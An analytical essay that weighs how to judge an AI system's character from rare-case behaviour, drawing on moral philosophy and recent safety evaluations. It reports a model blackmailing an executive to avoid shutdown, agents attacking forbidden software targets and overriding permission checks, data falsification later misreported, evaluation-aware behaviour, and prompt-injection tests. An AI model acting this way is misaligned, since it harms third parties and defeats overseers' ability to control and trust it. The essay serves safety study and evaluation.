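Researchers can also learn how people behave in rare situations by staging them. In a 1966 experiment, a man claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient an obviously excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do so when another experimenter stopped them. Otherwise, the hospitals might have learned about the problem only when a patient died. But a later study, in which the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, did not get the same result. A staged test may therefore reveal little about situations that differ in details like these.

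Some tests would be wrong to stage. Alfano points out that testing scientifically whether someone is a saint would require systematically tempting and tormenting them, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. Asking for consent would reveal the test. Researchers have instead interviewed 25 winners of an award for extraordinary volunteering and 25 ordinary people, and found that the winners were better at combining their own interests with those of their communities. The interviews are useful evidence of what the winners care about, but they don't show what the winners would do under threat.

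### Knowing why someone acts

Vranas compares people to a device that produces numbers by a fixed rule. Anyone who doesn't know the rule should treat the numbers as random, even though they aren't. He accepts that better methods may one day let us predict behaviour that now looks unpredictable. Knowing someone's reasons is a little like knowing part of the rule.

Suppose the colleague once saw the doctor tell a patient about a mistake that nobody else would have noticed, although admitting it cost her £2,000. She said the patient had a right to know. Because she had to choose between telling the truth and keeping her money, this one occasion is better evidence of what she would do if someone threatened her savings than hundreds of consultations in which she had nothing to lose.

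But the colleague has to infer her reasons from what she says and does, and he may be wrong. Vranas notes that judgements of a person's character correlate only weakly with how the person behaves, even when they are made by people who know the person well. And someone who gives up £2,000 for the truth may not give up everything she has. The colleague has some reason to expect her to stay honest if a lie would save her a few thousand pounds more, but he knows very little about what she would do if someone threatened her child.

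## Judging an AI system by its behaviour in rare cases

The doctor's colleague can accept knowing so little about what the doctor would do if someone threatened her child, because nobody is ever likely to threaten the child. The developer of a popular AI system has more reason to worry. Some situations, called tail cases, are so rare that testing seldom or never includes them, but they may arise every day once millions of people use the system.

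Most of the relevant research is about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the researchers rarely mention virtue. Except where a researcher compares a model with a human character, the parallels with the doctor, Milgram's subjects and Huck apply the philosophers' arguments to AI, which those philosophers were not discussing.

### Why rare cases matter more at scale

Suppose a model behaves badly in one interaction in 10 million. If its developer tests 100,000 interactions, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000, or about 1 per cent. If the model handled a billion interactions a day, it would behave badly about 100 times a day. The doctor, with 90,000 consultations in her career, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of meeting a situation that rare.

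A profession as a whole meets rare situations. If 300,000 doctors each had 3,000 consultations a year, something that happens once in 10 million consultations would happen about 90 times a year. But those doctors would respond differently from one another, and some would tell the truth. Copies of a model share dispositions, so if one copy always fails in a certain situation, they all do, but a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once.

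Hostile users make the problem worse because they can try thousands of requests for harmful help and tell others when one works. A case that was one in 10 million last week may therefore be common this week. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, which hid hostile instructions in material the model had to read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. This applies the strict test to a finite list, which makes sense because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

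Having more users does not make a model's character worse. A model that fails once in 10 million interactions has the same weighted reliability whether it has ten users or a billion. The number of users changes how much harm the disposition does, much as moving to a war zone changed how often the doctor lied, so it matters a great deal in deciding whether to release the model.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

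*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that further training only makes those outputs improbable. A model may therefore pass every test and still have the tendency. Even after 100,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the rate in the example.

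*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to do better on a narrow version of the problem, estimating how often a small model would produce one particular word or part of a word across a large range of prompts. The best methods looked for prompts that made this output more likely, then corrected their estimates for over-representing those prompts. Their average errors were between a third and a half of the errors from always guessing the same probability.

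Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set than they had tested. Their method relies on the way a model's response to the same query can vary. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times and complies once, the request has an "elicitation probability" of about 0.001, though a single test would probably have shown only a refusal. They measured these probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries, took the ten highest, and extrapolated from them.

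The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as the worst flood in a century. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The method assumes that −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* is multiplied by ten. Suppose *p* is 0.0001 for one query in 100 and 0.001 for one in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.89, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.02. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would therefore expect about one query in 100,000 to elicit the behaviour at least 2% of the time.

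Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error across all their forecasts of the worst query in these misuse tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some were far off. They underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. An underestimate can persuade a developer to release a dangerous model.

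They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion interactions requires six. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers, though hostile users have good reason to send different ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how responses to a single query vary, using 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models. When one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

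Because 10,000 answers per question is a lot to sample, the researchers also found a shortcut. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that is 10,000 times more likely under the unsafe version therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This gave estimates similar to those from brute-force sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers made the comparison with human character themselves, in the title of their research grant, "What Can Mr. Hyde Tell Us About Dr. Jekyll?" The method can't be used on people, though, because nobody can make a dishonest copy of a person to find out how close the original is to lying.

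The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access. It steers tests towards increasingly severe behaviour while tracking how unlikely each step was, and the paper reports needing as few as 200 evaluations. But the behaviour measured was excessive use of computing resources, and the probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, not to what real users ask.

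Estimates can also be hard to check for accuracy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where checking by ordinary sampling is impractical. It proposes scoring rules that give a method its best expected score for reporting the true probability.

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI tests it by replaying past conversations instead of inventing prompts. OpenAI registered its predictions in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the replays predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Replays work least well for agents, meaning models that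 carry out tasks using files, websites and other tools, because testers have to simulate everything the agent interacts with.

Replays also can't show much about behaviour so rare that it may not appear in the replayed conversations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. Its automated monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and none as part of a broader harmful plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, zero flags in 54,218 tasks can't rule out a rate of one in 20,000.

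### Building the rare situation

Researchers can also stage a situation, as Milgram did, instead of waiting for it to occur. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to company email discovered that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs.

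In a more recent example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether Astra would attack outside software to get the answers to difficult cybersecurity challenges. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world's responses, so Astra could not affect any real system. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside software in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent.

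AISI published its own report later that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives its rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The earlier figure of 12 per cent for Astra may come from a different set of runs, so the comparison between models in the later report is more useful than either Astra figure alone.

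In a similar test by OpenAI, the ranking of the two models was reversed. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. A reader who saw only OpenAI's test would therefore draw the opposite conclusion about which model respects limits from one who saw only AISI's. Hartshorne and May had the same difficulty with schoolchildren. Astra may have a reliable disposition to leave one kind of forbidden target alone and a much weaker disposition to leave others alone, which would be a local trait in Doris's sense.

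Critics object that staged scenarios are contrived. Anthropic deliberately left its models few ways to pursue their goals besides blackmail, and few users will ever give a model the chance to blackmail anyone. Jones and colleagues similarly note that searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice and still miss others that matter.

This is a good objection to treating 96 per cent or 12 per cent as a forecast of everyday conduct. To get a forecast, we would have to multiply the rate in the scenario by how often such scenarios arise. If one interaction in a million resembled AISI's scenario and Astra attacked in 12 per cent of them, a billion interactions a day would produce 120 attacks a day. If only one in a trillion did, there would be one attack about every 20 years. Nobody knows how often such scenarios arise, but the staged test does measure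 how often Astra attacks in them.

The objection is also weaker against AISI's scenario than against Anthropic's, because AISI based its scenario on attacks that models had already carried out on real software projects, and it had seen similar conduct in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a July 2026 test with open internet access. The blogger Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to win over a volunteer who maintained real software. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. But the agents were in a test with some safety filters off, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary users would see similar behaviour.

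### Models that notice the test

Milgram's critics ask whether his subjects believed the shocks were real. Language models may also suspect that they are being tested, and some evidence suggests they often do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

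A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better, as the doctor might be more careful when her colleague is in the room. Anthropic found such a pattern in *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

The effect could also go the other way, because a model that believes the victims are imaginary may not hold back. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nobody can be hurt, the 12 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. But a model that is harmless only when it guesses correctly isn't safe, and in earlier incidents, models from other developers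 wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted.

More realistic tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the replays of employees' tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6 per cent of the time. That is far less than in Apollo's scenarios but more than the 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

### Looking for a model's reasons

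A language model can attack the wrong target because it misunderstood its instructions, or because it understood them but put the task ahead of them. Under the reasons condition, the second case should count more heavily. The obvious place to look for the model's reason is its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

AISI examined a subset of runs in which Astra was more likely to go out of bounds. In all of them, Astra discussed the limits of the exercise in its chain of thought, and it often attacked anyway. Astra frequently asked for permission first, but sometimes it went ahead after receiving only an automatic reply, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. A misunderstanding is unlikely to explain those cases.

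But a chain of thought may leave out what caused the behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that Astra can do more without writing down any reasoning. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good reasons than an incriminating one is of bad reasons. Even an incriminating one can mislead, because the reasoning written before an action may not have caused it.

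Changing the circumstances is often more informative, as it was with the shopkeeper and the tourist. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number of runs with attacks fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500, so most of the attacks seem to have depended on instructions that didn't clearly forbid them. This partly excuses those attacks, and OpenAI notes that AISI considers unclear instructions a possible contributing cause of the July incident. It doesn't excuse the attacks in the two runs with the more explicit instructions.

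In a similar comparison by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, although the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. Perhaps the explanation gave Astra a reason that outweighed whatever had led it to falsify data, or perhaps it only made it more obvious what the right answer was or that this was a test.

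Such comparisons are easier to interpret for a model than for a person. Milgram tested each subject in only one version of his experiment, but researchers can put the same model through both versions of a scenario thousands of times, without its memory of the first affecting its behaviour in the second.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day reveal more directly why a model behaves as it does. To make the unsafe versions of their models, Angell and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, averaged each set, and added the difference between the averages back into the model to make harmful answers more likely. This shows that amplifying a pattern inside the model can cause harmful answers, but not that the same pattern caused the unaltered model's harmful answers.

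### A model's verdict on its own conduct

Frank and Walter would both betray Rosa under torture, but only Frank would be ashamed of it. We can similarly ask a model to judge what it has done or would do. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra sometimes justified its attacks by saying they were not dangerous or not forbidden. In Apollo's tests, when someone asked Astra about data it had falsified, it sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction.

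Neither response is good, but neither clearly shows that the model approves of what it did. The model may have said "It wasn't forbidden" because it misunderstood the rules, and a model that repeats a false claim may be trying to keep its story consistent. If it approved of falsifying data in general, we would expect it to do so more often than once in about 600 runs.

Condemnation is no easier to interpret. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, so a model will probably say that blackmail is wrong whether or not it would blackmail anyone. Its verdict is then weak evidence of what it would do, like the forecasts of Milgram's respondents, who all said they would stop. A model may also have learned a bad standard from its training, as Huck did from his town, and sincerely (if that word applies to a model) condemn something it was right to do.

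We can check whether a model's verdict on an action affects what it does. If it condemns an action when asked beforehand and then takes it anyway, its disapproval is poor evidence of how it will behave. But if asking it to assess a plan first makes it drop the bad ones, its verdicts at least help to govern its actions, and they are useful evidence even if the model feels nothing about them.

### Who earns the credit

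OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with many chances to do damage, such as sending confidential data to the wrong person. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

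With the policy, Sol is in much the same position as Ruth, whose clinic sent out patients' records before she arrived. Its conduct improved a great deal because someone else had seen the danger, and OpenAI deserves the credit for that. Astra did nearly as well without the policy, so its good results depend less on this safeguard.

OpenAI deserves credit for training Astra's dispositions, but they are still Astra's, just as the doctor's honesty is hers even though her parents deserve credit for teaching her to tell the truth. This is consistent with Adams's view of virtue as a gift. Training changes how a model tends to respond, while a filter that blocks its answers changes only what reaches the user. A filtered model can therefore be part of a safe product without having a safe disposition. For this reason, AISI switched off the filters designed to block cyberattacks before testing Astra,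 so its results are evidence more about the model than about the product people use.

A model would have to notice its own weakness and guard against it to earn credit as Helen did. Astra's requests for permission look a little like this, and according to Help Net Security the two older models never made any. But the requests don't protect anyone, because an automatic reply can cancel the precaution.

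Similarly, a developer who couldn't have foreseen a failure is less to blame for it than one who had read about the same failure in a rival's incident report. After July 2026, no developer could say that unsanctioned attacks by agents were unforeseeable. Users are partly at fault if they give an agent wide powers and vague instructions, but most know far less about its weaknesses than its developer does.

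### Whether a model has any character

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that a model has a character to judge. Adams's definition of virtue supports this view, because being for the good can involve desires, emotions or feelings, and it is at best unclear whether a language model has them. If honesty requires caring about the truth, a model that never said anything false might still not be honest.

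Another argument for the same conclusion applies whether or not models have feelings. A lasting quality should survive small changes in circumstances, and some of a model's dispositions don't. Angell and colleagues had a second model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model answering them. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A disposition this sensitive to wording is much narrower than even Doris's narrowest local traits.

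It is also unclear whether the character would belong to the model itself or to the model under particular instructions. Businesses give the same model different standing instructions, so that it acts as a health adviser in one place and a salesman in another. Its tendencies may change with those instructions, unlike the character of an employee who changes jobs. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of such instructions to forecast which would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power.

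These are strong reasons not to call a model honest or cruel without qualification. But people can still assess its dispositions, because dispositions don't require feelings. A wine glass is fragile even though it has no attitude to being dropped. AISI already takes this approach when it says that models "cheat" on tests, a label it applies "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". AISI still considers cheating a concern because it can mislead people who can't easily check a model's work.

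Sensitivity to wording makes the assessment harder but not pointless. A tester has to try many versions of a request and report a range of probabilities instead of one. A hospital choosing a model to write letters to patients can then ask how often the model gets a diagnosis wrong, whether it makes this mistake more often when the news is bad, and whether anyone has tested it on letters like the hospital's own. The hospital doesn't need to decide whether the model is honest, and it should probably avoid calling it that, since patients may think the model cares whether they know the truth.
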